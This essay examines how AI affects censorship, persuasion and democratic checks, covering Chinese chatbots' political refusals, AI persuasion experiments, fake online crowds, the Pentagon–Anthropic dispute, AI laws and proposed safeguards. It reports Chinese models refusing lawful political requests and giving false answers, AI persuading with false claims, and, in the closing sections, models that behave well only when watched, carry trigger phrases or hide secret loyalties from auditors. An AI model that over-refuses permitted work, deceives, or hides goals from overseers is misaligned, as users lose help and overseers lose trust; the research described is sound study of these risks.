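A chatbot can hinder a protest before it starts by refusing to help write a leaflet, whereas police cameras identify people who have already joined. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and to avoid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Companies must pass a security assessment before launch. By November 2025 they had registered 611 services, according to the think tank CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

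In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the four models from China refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, while the other five refused less than 3% of the time. One Chinese model gave a false answer instead of refusing, describing Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

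The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models were not just generally weaker or more cautious. Of the four Chinese models, ChatGLM refused least often, and it was the only one released before the rules took effect. But Pan and Xu could not show that the rules caused the difference, and seven of their nine models date from 2023.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and varied only the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often the models refused.

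| Where the activity takes place | Models developed in China | Models developed in the US |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86% | 23% |
| A foreign democracy | 24% | 0% |
| An invented country | 29% | 0.3% |

The Chinese model Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. It refused to help with the same petition in a Chinese city and referred the user to official channels.

Chinese models also refused 60% of requests to organise people, but only 33% of requests to express an opinion. Even when the requests supported the government, the models refused 54% of those to organise lawful activity, but only 24% of those to express the same view. Earlier research on Chinese social media by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found a similar pattern, in which censors left much harsh criticism online but removed posts that could bring people together. A ruler who followed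 Kuran's theory would censor in this way, because the posts that threaten him most show people how many others would act.

These results don't show that Chinese models are especially strict about politics in general. Liu and colleagues also compared political requests with other harmful ones, and the difference they found between Chinese and American models could easily be due to chance. A refusal isn't always censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found very high refusal rates in Russian for the Russian models YandexGPT and GigaChat, but notes that some answers counted as refusals came from models that didn't recognise the politician.

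Censorship can also affect people outside the country that ordered it. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that DeepSeek's R1 model censors in several languages and passes this censorship on to other models trained on its answers. Even models from developers that China does not regulate may reflect some of its influence, because text from state media gets into their training data. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

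Determined users can often get around such limits, but most people don't make the effort. In an experiment, Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave students in Beijing free software for reaching blocked websites, and nearly half never used it. Free access alone did not lead the students to read more politically sensitive news.

### What a ruler doesn't hear

Censorship can also harm the ruler. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI will not correct a dictator's ignorance and may make it worse. If citizens hide their opinions and officials hide their failures, an AI system trained on what they say will mostly confirm what the ruler already believes. The ruler acts on its advice, people learn what he wants to hear, and the next system trains on even worse data. In a democracy, a free press and lost elections can correct a leader's mistaken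 beliefs.

The chatbot tests give this argument some support. Chinese models refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone, although such criticism can help a ruler find corrupt officials. Yet when Liu and colleagues asked the models only to classify these requests, three of the four correctly classified them as harmless about 95% of the time. The developers may have blocked too much because the government punishes them only for what they let through.

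Still, a badly informed ruler can last a long time. During China's Great Leap Forward, officials exaggerated harvests, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. Mao remained chairman of the Communist Party until he died in 1976. A ruler whose income came from automated factories would have even less need to know what farmers thought. He could also learn something from private messages, until people realised he was reading them and began to lie in them too.

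### What the law protects, and from whom

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains the government. A private company may generally delete a post, close an account or stop its chatbot from discussing a subject, and a user who sues it for violating free speech will almost always lose.

The US Supreme Court decided three relevant cases in 2024. One of them, *Moody v. NetChoice*, concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court sent the challenges to both laws back to lower courts, but the majority said that choosing and arranging other people's posts can be the platform's own protected speech, and that a state may not interfere just to get a better balance of opinions. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether this would still hold if a company left the choice to an AI system, and the Court did not answer.

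The other two cases concerned officials who use private companies to silence people. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, the gun lobby group accused New York's financial regulator of pressing insurers to drop it. The Court unanimously held that an official may not coerce companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. The Court rejected the case without deciding whether the pressure was lawful, because the plaintiffs had not shown that it had caused the removals or was likely to cause more.

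It is illegal for officials to coerce companies into suppressing speech, but the victims may be unable to prove that it happened. Proof would be even harder with a chatbot, because usually only the user sees a refusal, whereas researchers can find and count deleted posts. Officials can also influence companies without threatening them. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". A developer that wants those contracts may find it cheaper to adjust the model for everyone than to maintain a separate version for the government.

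European law gives people more protection against companies than US law does. The European Convention on Human Rights, like the First Amendment, mainly binds governments, but the court that enforces it has said that a government may have to protect speakers from private owners. In *Appleby v. United Kingdom* (2003), the owner of a shopping centre stopped campaigners from collecting signatures there. The campaigners lost their case because they could collect signatures elsewhere. The court added that the answer might differ if a ban left people with no effective way to speak, as in a town controlled entirely by a private body. The US Supreme Court ruled for a leafleter in a company town in 1946, but later judges have read that decision narrowly.

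The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring platforms to explain why they removed a post, let the user appeal, and take account of free expression when they apply their rules. The largest platforms must also assess the risks they create for public debate and elections. It is less clear how far the Act covers chatbots, because it was written for search engines and services that store or spread what users post. European governments also have more freedom than American ones to ban speech themselves. Germany, for example, makes Holocaust denial a crime.

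### When AI handles both ends of a conversation

Most of these rules concern what people publish. AI assistants could also affect speech while someone is still writing, and again when the recipient's assistant decides which messages to show or summarise. Suppose a nurse wants to tell 200 colleagues about unsafe staffing at their hospital. Her assistant suggests a milder version, and she accepts it because she is tired. Many of her colleagues' assistants then file the message under routine announcements. Nobody has banned her message, and she may conclude that her colleagues don't care.

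A company could affect most conversations without having a monopoly. If it serves 40% of people, and people choose their assistants independently, 64% of conversations between two people include at least one of its users. For a group of five organisers, the chance is 92%. The company could then see most groups' plans, and so could a government that could compel it to hand over the data.

Competition would help people who knew they had a problem. The nurse could switch to another company, run an open-weight model on her own computer or write the message herself. But she couldn't choose her colleagues' assistants. If the leading companies all followed the same government guidance, switching between them wouldn't help her either.

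### Arguing against a machine

People who rely on their own voices could also remain entirely free to speak but lose influence because they cannot compete with AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In most of their experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without knowing which, and rated it again. The table shows how far their ratings moved compared with those of participants who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

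| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Additional points when AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had picked the topics, prepared for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching against the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p, and AI by about 21p.

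AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people were very bad at noticing them. Voters who expect to recognise a dishonest chatbot are therefore probably overconfident.

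Five to ten months later, most of the effect had faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The donation effect was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to a stranger for a median of 14 minutes, and few voters would give a campaign that much time. Repeated conversations might keep the effect alive, but the experiments did not test this.

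Cheap persuasion could also help weaker groups, because a small charity could afford advocacy that only a large one can buy now. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conversations with AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. But if everyone rents the same few models, their suppliers could decide which causes get good arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers would have this power even if every campaign had equal access.

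### Crowds that may not exist

Some uses of AI could influence public debate without anyone having to win an argument. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn about groups of AI agents that work together online and imitate how people behave in a community. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) examines the risks of such swarms for democracy and development in Africa. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe the effect of swarms as "not predetermined", and there are few direct measurements of it.

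Artificial crowds existed before advanced AI. King, Pan and Roberts estimated in 2017 that people working for the Chinese government posted about 448 million social media comments a year under false identities. The posts mostly praised the country or changed the subject and seldom argued with critics. When the US telecoms regulator asked for opinions on internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one college student had submitted 7.7 million of them with simple software.

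AI can make each fake persona more convincing. In 2024 and 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts in a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments over four months, some under invented identities, such as that of a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them. In a draft paper, the researchers claimed that the comments were several times as persuasive as human ones, but they dropped plans to publish after an outcry, so this figure is weak evidence.

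The ten protesters show why such accounts could matter even if they persuaded nobody. Suppose people discuss the protest online first, and everyone suspects that half of the accounts belong to machines. The second person, who would join if one real person were going, sees one account promising to go and counts it as half a person. She stays at home, and so does everyone after her. A politician who receives 50,000 letters about a planned prison similarly cannot tell how many real people wrote them, so he may ignore them all, even though people still have the right to write to him.

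People can get around this by meeting in person, because a crowd is hard to fake to the people standing in it. Platforms could also verify that each account belongs to a real person, but requiring everyone to register under their own name would make the surveillance problem worse.

### Small effects on elections

Paid political persuasion has usually had little measurable effect. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns and estimated that canvassing, mail and similar contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Russia's false Twitter accounts from the 2016 US election. They found that about 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to the accounts' posts, and they found no measurable change in attitudes or voting behaviour.

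AI may persuade voters better than leaflets do. Lin and colleagues (2025) found that a conversation with a chatbot moved supporters of Donald Trump about four points out of 100 towards Kamala Harris, and that the effects in Canada and Poland were around ten points. Those are changes in what people told researchers, not in votes cast. If AI talked to one voter in 20 and made 2% of them switch sides, it would change one vote in 1,000. Most elections are not close enough for that to change the result, but in 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million.

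Past results also come mostly from contests in which both sides campaigned and partly cancelled each other out, so they are weaker evidence about a country where one side controls the best AI and the assistants that voters use every day. Even there, persuasion might be less useful to a ruler than preventing opponents from finding each other, which election studies don't measure.

### What critics can do with AI

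Journalists and dissidents use AI too. In 2023 the New York Times trained a system to find bomb craters in satellite images of southern Gaza, and reporters then checked the results by hand. The search would have taken far longer without AI. Translation software lets a small newsroom read foreign company records, and a dissident can use AI to disguise a writing style that might identify her.

Venezuela shows both the value of such tools and their limits. President Nicolás Maduro claimed victory in the election of July 2024, although tally sheets collected by the opposition showed he had lost heavily. As the government arrested journalists, a group of news organisations began presenting their reports through two AI-generated newsreaders, so that no reporter had to appear on screen. The news got out, and many governments refused to recognise the result. But Maduro still had the army's support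 and was sworn in for another term in January 2025.

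## Whether elections, courts and legislatures could restrain a dominant actor

Nicolás Maduro governed Venezuela for another 17 months after losing the 2024 presidential election, because the people who could have removed him chose not to. In January 2026 American troops captured him, and his vice-president took over.

Election results, court rulings and budget votes are all instructions, and a ruler who dislikes one will comply only if other people make him. A dominant actor would never have to comply, because by definition no coalition can restrain it. Elections, courts and legislatures are therefore useful mainly for stopping someone from becoming dominant, and they can do that only while enough people carry out their decisions.

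### Who carries out the decisions

Courts control neither soldiers nor money, as Alexander Hamilton pointed out in 1788. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used National Guard troops to keep nine black students out of a school in Little Rock, although a federal court had ordered it to integrate. The students got in because President Eisenhower sent about a thousand paratroopers. The Cherokee had also won in court, but no president sent soldiers to Georgia to enforce the ruling. The marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department, so a judge who rules against a president depends on the president's own staff to carry out the decision.

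A legislature's strongest power is usually its control of money. In 1862 the lower house of Prussia's parliament refused to fund a larger army. The new chief minister, Otto von Bismarck, collected taxes and spent them without an approved budget for four years. He could do this because tax officials kept working and most people kept paying. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, parliament approved the spending after the fact. A ruler with an automated tax office would need the cooperation of fewer officials than Bismarck did.

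Legislators also have to know what the government is doing. In the 1980s Congress barred the Reagan administration from funding the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. Officials secretly sold missiles to Iran and gave the rebels some of the proceeds. A Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales. If AI had run the operation, fewer people would have known enough to leak it.

Elections work only if rulers who lose them leave office. Yahya Jammeh had ruled the Gambia for 22 years when he lost the election of December 2016. He conceded on television, then changed his mind a week later. He went into exile only after neighbouring countries sent troops across the border in January and the head of the Gambian army said his men would not fight them. A ruler with a strong automated army would not have to fear foreign troops or soldiers who refuse to fight.

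Legislatures and courts can act quickly when people back them. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Within three hours, 190 of its 300 members had got into the chamber, some by climbing fences, and voted unanimously to end martial law. Commanders later testified that Yoon had ordered them to drag the members out, but the soldiers did little to stop the vote. Yoon lifted martial law before dawn, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later.

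### How elected leaders dismantle checks

Most leaders who want to escape such checks try to do so without military force. In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo found that classic coups and blatant election-day fraud had become rarer since the Cold War. She described a subtler method, executive aggrandisement, in which an elected leader weakens courts, the press and other checks one at a time, usually through votes in parliament or referendums. Turkey and Ecuador were among her examples. Because each change may be legal, citizens find it hard to agree on when the leader has gone too far, and in Weingast's game they need that agreement to restrain the leader.

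Hungary shows why a court victory can come too late. In 2011 Viktor Orbán's government lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200 of them. The European Union's highest court ruled against the change in 2012. Hungary accepted the ruling and offered compensation, but it had already given many of the senior posts to other people, and few of the removed judges got them back.

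V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that asks thousands of experts to rate countries, counted 45 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2024 and 19 that were becoming more democratic. Twenty-seven of the 45 had been democracies when their decline began, and only 9 of those still were. The ratings depend on experts' judgement, though. Andrew Little and Anne Meng (2024) looked at more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. Both could be right if leaders have been weakening checks in ways that do not show up in election results.

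In *How Democracies Prevail* (2021), Vanessa Boese and colleagues distinguished democracies that never begin a serious decline from those that begin one but stop before they become dictatorships. Most democracies since 1900 have avoided serious decline, but only about one in five of those that began one stopped in time. Between 1993 and the end of the study there were 59 serious declines, and 36 ended in the breakdown of democracy. Wealth made a decline less likely to begin but did not help to stop one. Courts that could constrain the government helped both to prevent declines and to stop them.

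Breakdown has often been temporary. Marina Nord and colleagues, in *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (2025), found that 52% of declines since 1900 turned into recoveries, as did 73% of those in the past 30 years. These figures include declines in countries that were already dictatorships, so they don't contradict the one-in-five figure. Together the two studies suggest that a democracy in serious decline will probably break down but has a fair chance of recovering later.

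A country run by AI may not have the same chance of recovering democracy as countries did in the past. Those recoveries relied on voters, protesters, judges, soldiers or foreign governments whom the ruler could not ignore. If a leader replaced the people he needed with AI before democracy was restored, the country could lose its means of recovery. The historical evidence is therefore a better guide to how leaders weaken checks than to how long an automated dictatorship would last.

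### Institutions that go on meeting

When Augustus took control of Rome, he kept the Senate and the consuls and claimed to have restored the republic. He also commanded most of the legions. The Senate continued to meet for centuries after it lost the power to refuse an emperor anything important.

AI could leave a modern parliament in a similar position even if nobody planned it. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed a law that stopped the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. Its sponsor, Ramiro Rosário, then revealed that ChatGPT had written it and that he had submitted it to his 35 colleagues unchanged. The law did no harm and was short enough for any councillor to read in minutes.

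Governments could soon produce far more text than anyone can read. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Transportation Department planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations, and that its top lawyer had told staff the rules only needed to be good enough. Suppose a parliamentary committee has 12 staff who can each check 30 pages a day. If ministries using AI issue 6,000 pages a day, the staff can check 6% of them.

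A minister who hid one clause, perhaps to give his office control of the election commission's computers, would have a 94% chance of getting it past the people spot-checking the text. If he did this 50 times and they chose pages at random, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one clause. Spot checks therefore give little protection against an official who needs to cheat only once, though they can catch one who cheats often.

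The committee could use AI to read everything, which might be a great improvement because legislators don't do so now. In December 2022 Congress passed a 4,155-page spending bill within four days of its publication. An AI reviewer working for the committee could find the minister's clause in seconds. But this becomes dangerous if the ministry and the committee rely on the same supplier, or if the committee's members can no longer judge whether the reviewer is right. The members would still hold hearings and cast votes, but they would base their decisions on whatever the system showed them.

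*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) considers how AI could change government at three levels. Officials may hand individual decisions to AI, such as whether to grant a permit. Agencies may reorganise around software, so that the few people who design the system matter more than the many who once handled cases, as happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme. How citizens tell a government what they want may also change. A person who appeals against a refusal might deal only with another part of the same system.

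Bullock and his co-authors also give a reason to expect governments to adopt AI slowly. One government tried software that detects fraudulent companies. Inspectors confirmed that the companies it flagged didn't exist, but the tax department often failed to follow up because it had no procedure for doing so. Clumsy organisations may keep human officials in charge for years after AI could do their jobs. That delay gives legislatures time to make rules, but only until agencies update their procedures.

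### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US Defense Department tried to punish Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, for refusing the department's terms. The dispute tested whether a company could restrain a government and whether courts would protect the company. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department had recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute.

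In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI made possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, and that no technology executive should have a veto.

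On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The first option would treat the company as a danger to national security, even though the second would treat it as essential. Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company that did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The department then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

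Anthropic challenged the declarations in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The law before her covered sabotage by an adversary, and she concluded that the department did not really fear sabotage. The day after the department finalised its decision, a senior official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract, and by April the government was discussing how to use Mythos. Lin granted a permanent order, after the government had obeyed her temporary one for more than five months.

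Four weeks later Anthropic lost the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), when the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the declaration under the second law by two votes to one. That law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The department had skipped the advance notice the law requires, but the judges treated this as a harmless error, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

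The courts reached opposite results partly because they applied different laws, but they also disagreed about why the government had acted. Judge Lin thought it wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought it had excluded a supplier for rejecting an essential contract term. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

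Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. For now, Anthropic can work for civilian agencies but not on defence contracts. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government only had to win one of the two cases to create problems for Anthropic and its customers.

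The courts still had some power over the government. Agencies had cut off Claude within hours of the president's post, but they obeyed when a single judge told them they could not enforce the ban. Many others also helped Anthropic at some risk to themselves, as group B does in Weingast's game. Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers and 149 former judges were among those who filed briefs supporting the company in the appeals court. Judges were more cautious about the armed forces. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the ban, it weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of managing military purchases during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A government that wanted to automate its forces would probably do so during such an emergency.

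Neither court required the Pentagon to respect Anthropic's two limits. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier, as it had already done with OpenAI. She also found that Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or enforce the limits after delivery. The appeals court gave more weight to the company's ability to train refusals into the next version. On either view, a supplier's refusal to help doesn't stop a government that can buy from another company.

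Hegseth's objection also has some merit. An AI developer that decided which operations an elected government could carry out would itself be an unaccountable power, and could coerce a country by withdrawing its service. Congress could settle the matter with a law limiting surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would bind both the Pentagon and every supplier. But it would probably have to override a presidential veto, and then find out whether the Pentagon was obeying the law.

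### Promises and laws

The United States has few binding rules specifically for AI companies. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the companies had promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. No court can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

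AI companies' disclosures only partly show that they have kept earlier voluntary promises. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) used these disclosures to score 16 companies on the commitments they had made to the White House from 2023 onwards. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting models from theft was 17%. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, especially on security, but outsiders cannot tell. Voluntary promises can still be useful, because they set a public standard and companies can adopt them much faster than a legislature can pass a law.

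The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue for developers of general-purpose models that break its rules, or up to $1.2 billion for a company with revenue of $40 billion a year. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and report serious incidents to the state, and bars them from punishing whistleblowers. Its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about 13 minutes of the same company's revenue. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027.

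Governments can also weaken laws before they take effect. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of its rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 or August 2028. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Fines would not deter a company that no government could force to pay. Mandatory reporting may be more valuable than fines, since legislators and the public would learn about dangerous capabilities while they can still respond.

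The EU's AI Act and US state AI laws would do little to stop a president who wanted robots that obeyed him alone. They mainly protect governments and the public from AI companies. The AI Act exempts military and national security uses, and US states have no authority over how the Pentagon fights.

### The case for adaptation

These concerns don't persuade people who think democracies have always looked unprepared for new technology. Goldstein and Salib argue in *Liberalism Forever* that markets and democratic government are the best institutions even for a distant future full of advanced AI. They compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw falling wages and concentrated ownership in early industrial economies and predicted a crisis. Instead, voters got welfare states, governments broke up Standard Oil, and coal miners' descendants found jobs that nobody in the nineteenth century foresaw.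 In their view, nobody had to plan these solutions in advance, because markets and elections kept producing new ones.

This record is impressive, but adaptation was slow. Britain's output per worker rose by about 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only about 12%, according to the economic historian Robert Allen's figures. Most working men got the vote decades after that. More importantly, employers and governments still needed huge numbers of people after the arrival of factories, electricity and computers, so workers who suffered from industrialisation could strike against it. Past success is much weaker evidence that societies would adapt to a technology that might take away that power.

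Goldstein and Salib emphasize democracy's ability to correct mistakes. Voters don't have to know which policy is best, as long as they notice that things are going badly and can remove the government. This ability is more valuable when the future is harder to predict. It works less well when things seem fine, as they might for years during gradual disempowerment.

Goldstein and Salib also use a model called selectorate theory to argue that elected leaders would keep serving the public. In this model, a leader has to satisfy the group whose support keeps him in power. Suppose he has £10 billion to spend. If he needs the support of 1,000 generals and businessmen, he can give each of them £10 million. If he needs 10 million voters, he can give each only £1,000, so he would do better to build a health service that each of them values at £1,500. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why AI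 would change this. But their argument assumes that the leader has to win elections to stay in office. If automated forces could keep him there, he might need to satisfy only the few engineers who controlled them, and he could do that with private payments instead of public services.

Goldstein and Salib think Kulveit and colleagues misuse the comparison with oil states, because Beblawi's theory of such states does not cover income earned within the country. They argue that a state that taxed AI would depend on the citizens who owned it, just as it now depends on workers. Redistribution would let more people buy shares in AI, so the state would depend on more of its citizens. It would also leave people with money to spend, so businesses would still have to produce what consumers wanted.

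If one company owned all the AI, they argue, its owners would be a tiny minority of voters, so a majority could heavily regulate the company or take it over and share the proceeds. Voters would probably want this, but they might not get it, because the company might by then run the government's computers, payments and defences. Parliament would have to act while officials could still seize the data centres and keep them working. If it waited for proof of a monopoly, it might be too late.

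Goldstein and Salib argue that one set of values could rule forever only through an institution with unchallenged military and economic power, and that no such institution has ever existed. They expect elections, separate branches of government and individual rights to prevent one from forming. Research on democratic backsliding partly supports this, since strong courts do seem to help. But in Forethought's coup scenarios, someone gets around these safeguards, so their existence isn't enough to show that they would prevent a coup.

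Goldstein and Salib accept that today's institutions may need radical changes, and give voting by AIs as an example. If AIs could vote and each cost $500 a year to run, anyone who spent $20 billion a year on them could match the votes of 40 million people. They suggest limiting AIs' total share of the vote or how fast AIs can multiply, and denying a vote to AIs that simply do what their owners want.

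Bullock and his colleagues are less confident that free societies will survive. They borrow from Acemoglu and Robinson's 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor* the idea that liberty exists only while the state and society are roughly equal in strength. If the state becomes too strong, it becomes a "despotic Leviathan" that can watch and control everyone, and if it becomes too weak, it becomes an "absent Leviathan" that cannot protect people from armed groups or powerful companies. AI could push a country in either direction. Police might use it to read every message, or private groups might acquire capabilities the police could not match.

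Goldstein and Salib suggest that rulers might still have to fear revolt because new technology could put powerful weapons within ordinary people's reach. That would restore some of the bargaining power people lost when their work was no longer needed. It would also push the country towards an absent Leviathan, because people could use the same weapons just as effectively against judges, newspapers or neighbours whose land they wanted.

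## Safeguards proposed and what each depends on

Most proposed safeguards are more peaceful than giving everyone powerful weapons, which would be a dangerous way to restrain a ruler. Some would have machines refuse illegal orders, as soldiers and officials can now. Others would stop one group from getting much better AI than everyone else, give citizens something valuable to withhold, or slow AI development. 80,000 Hours warns that people in authority might remove a safeguard when it became inconvenient, a problem that applies to nearly all of these proposals.

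### AI that refuses illegal orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that an AI agent should obey the people it works for only within the law. They call an agent without that limit an "AI henchman". The idea draws on the law of agency, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that agency law assumes these people must still obey the law themselves.

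O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to give AI agents duties, though not rights. They give the example of a prisoner whose eyesight will be permanently damaged unless he takes a medicine every day for a month. After he insults a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI, the prisoner has nobody to sue, because the law doesn't treat the AI as a person, the medical staff didn't know the note was false, and some states are immune from such claims. Fear of punishment wouldn't restrain the AI either, so O'Keefe and colleagues also want the law to require developers to build AI agents that obey their legal duties.

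Today's models can read statutes and court decisions directly and could ask a lawyer about hard cases, so programmers would not have to translate each law into computer code, as earlier proposals assumed. Before a government used an AI agent in policing, prisons or intelligence, the agent would have to pass a test of whether it refuses illegal orders. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests that Congress fund government AI only if agents pass this test. Courts could also cancel orders that came from an agent without such limits.

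A test can miss an agent that behaves well only when someone is watching, or one with a secret phrase that turns its limits off. The law may also be unclear. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan leave open whether the requirement would intrude on a president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) says that laws written for people may not cover acts that become harmful only at the speed and scale of AI. For example, an AI that looks up everyone's movements in public records creates a surveillance system, though a clerk does little harm by looking up one person's.

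Forethought suggests a simpler rule for armies: autonomous weapons should never fire on the country's own citizens, and only human soldiers should deal with a revolt. The weapons would then not have to decide whether a president or a court was right about the constitution. They could still fire on protesters if someone gave them false information that the protesters were foreign troops.

AI companies have gone further than legislators in requiring AI to follow the law. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, leading developers already instruct their agents to do so. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, the document it trains Claude to follow, forbids helping anyone to seize extreme and illegitimate power. But it covers only Anthropic's general-use models, not those the company trains for special purposes. The United States has no general law that requires government AI to refuse illegal orders.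 Legal scholars are still working out the details, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) shows. The report doesn't claim that the more than forty attendees agreed.

A determined leader could get around an AI's refusal by changing the law, ordering a version without limits, or buying from another supplier. In 2025, Forethought found some reassurance in the fact that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that this may not matter much, since Anthropic kept its terms and the Pentagon found other suppliers. Refusal would be a much stronger check if a law imposed the same limits on every supplier.

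### Looking for secret loyalties

A model could refuse every illegal order in testing and still have a secret loyalty. Forethought therefore proposes that independent auditors examine a model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced that data. It cites an experiment in which Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden aim and asked other researchers to find it. Teams that could examine the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. The result is encouraging, but the head of a company with a huge AI workforce could put far more effort into hiding a loyalty than the auditors could into finding it.

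Forethought also proposes ways to make secret loyalties harder to plant. Different human teams would control different stages of training, and several people would review all the code. The company would calculate a digital fingerprint of the finished model and store copies of the fingerprint in several safe places. If someone later altered the model, its fingerprint would no longer match the stored copies. This check couldn't detect a secret loyalty planted before the original fingerprint was calculated.

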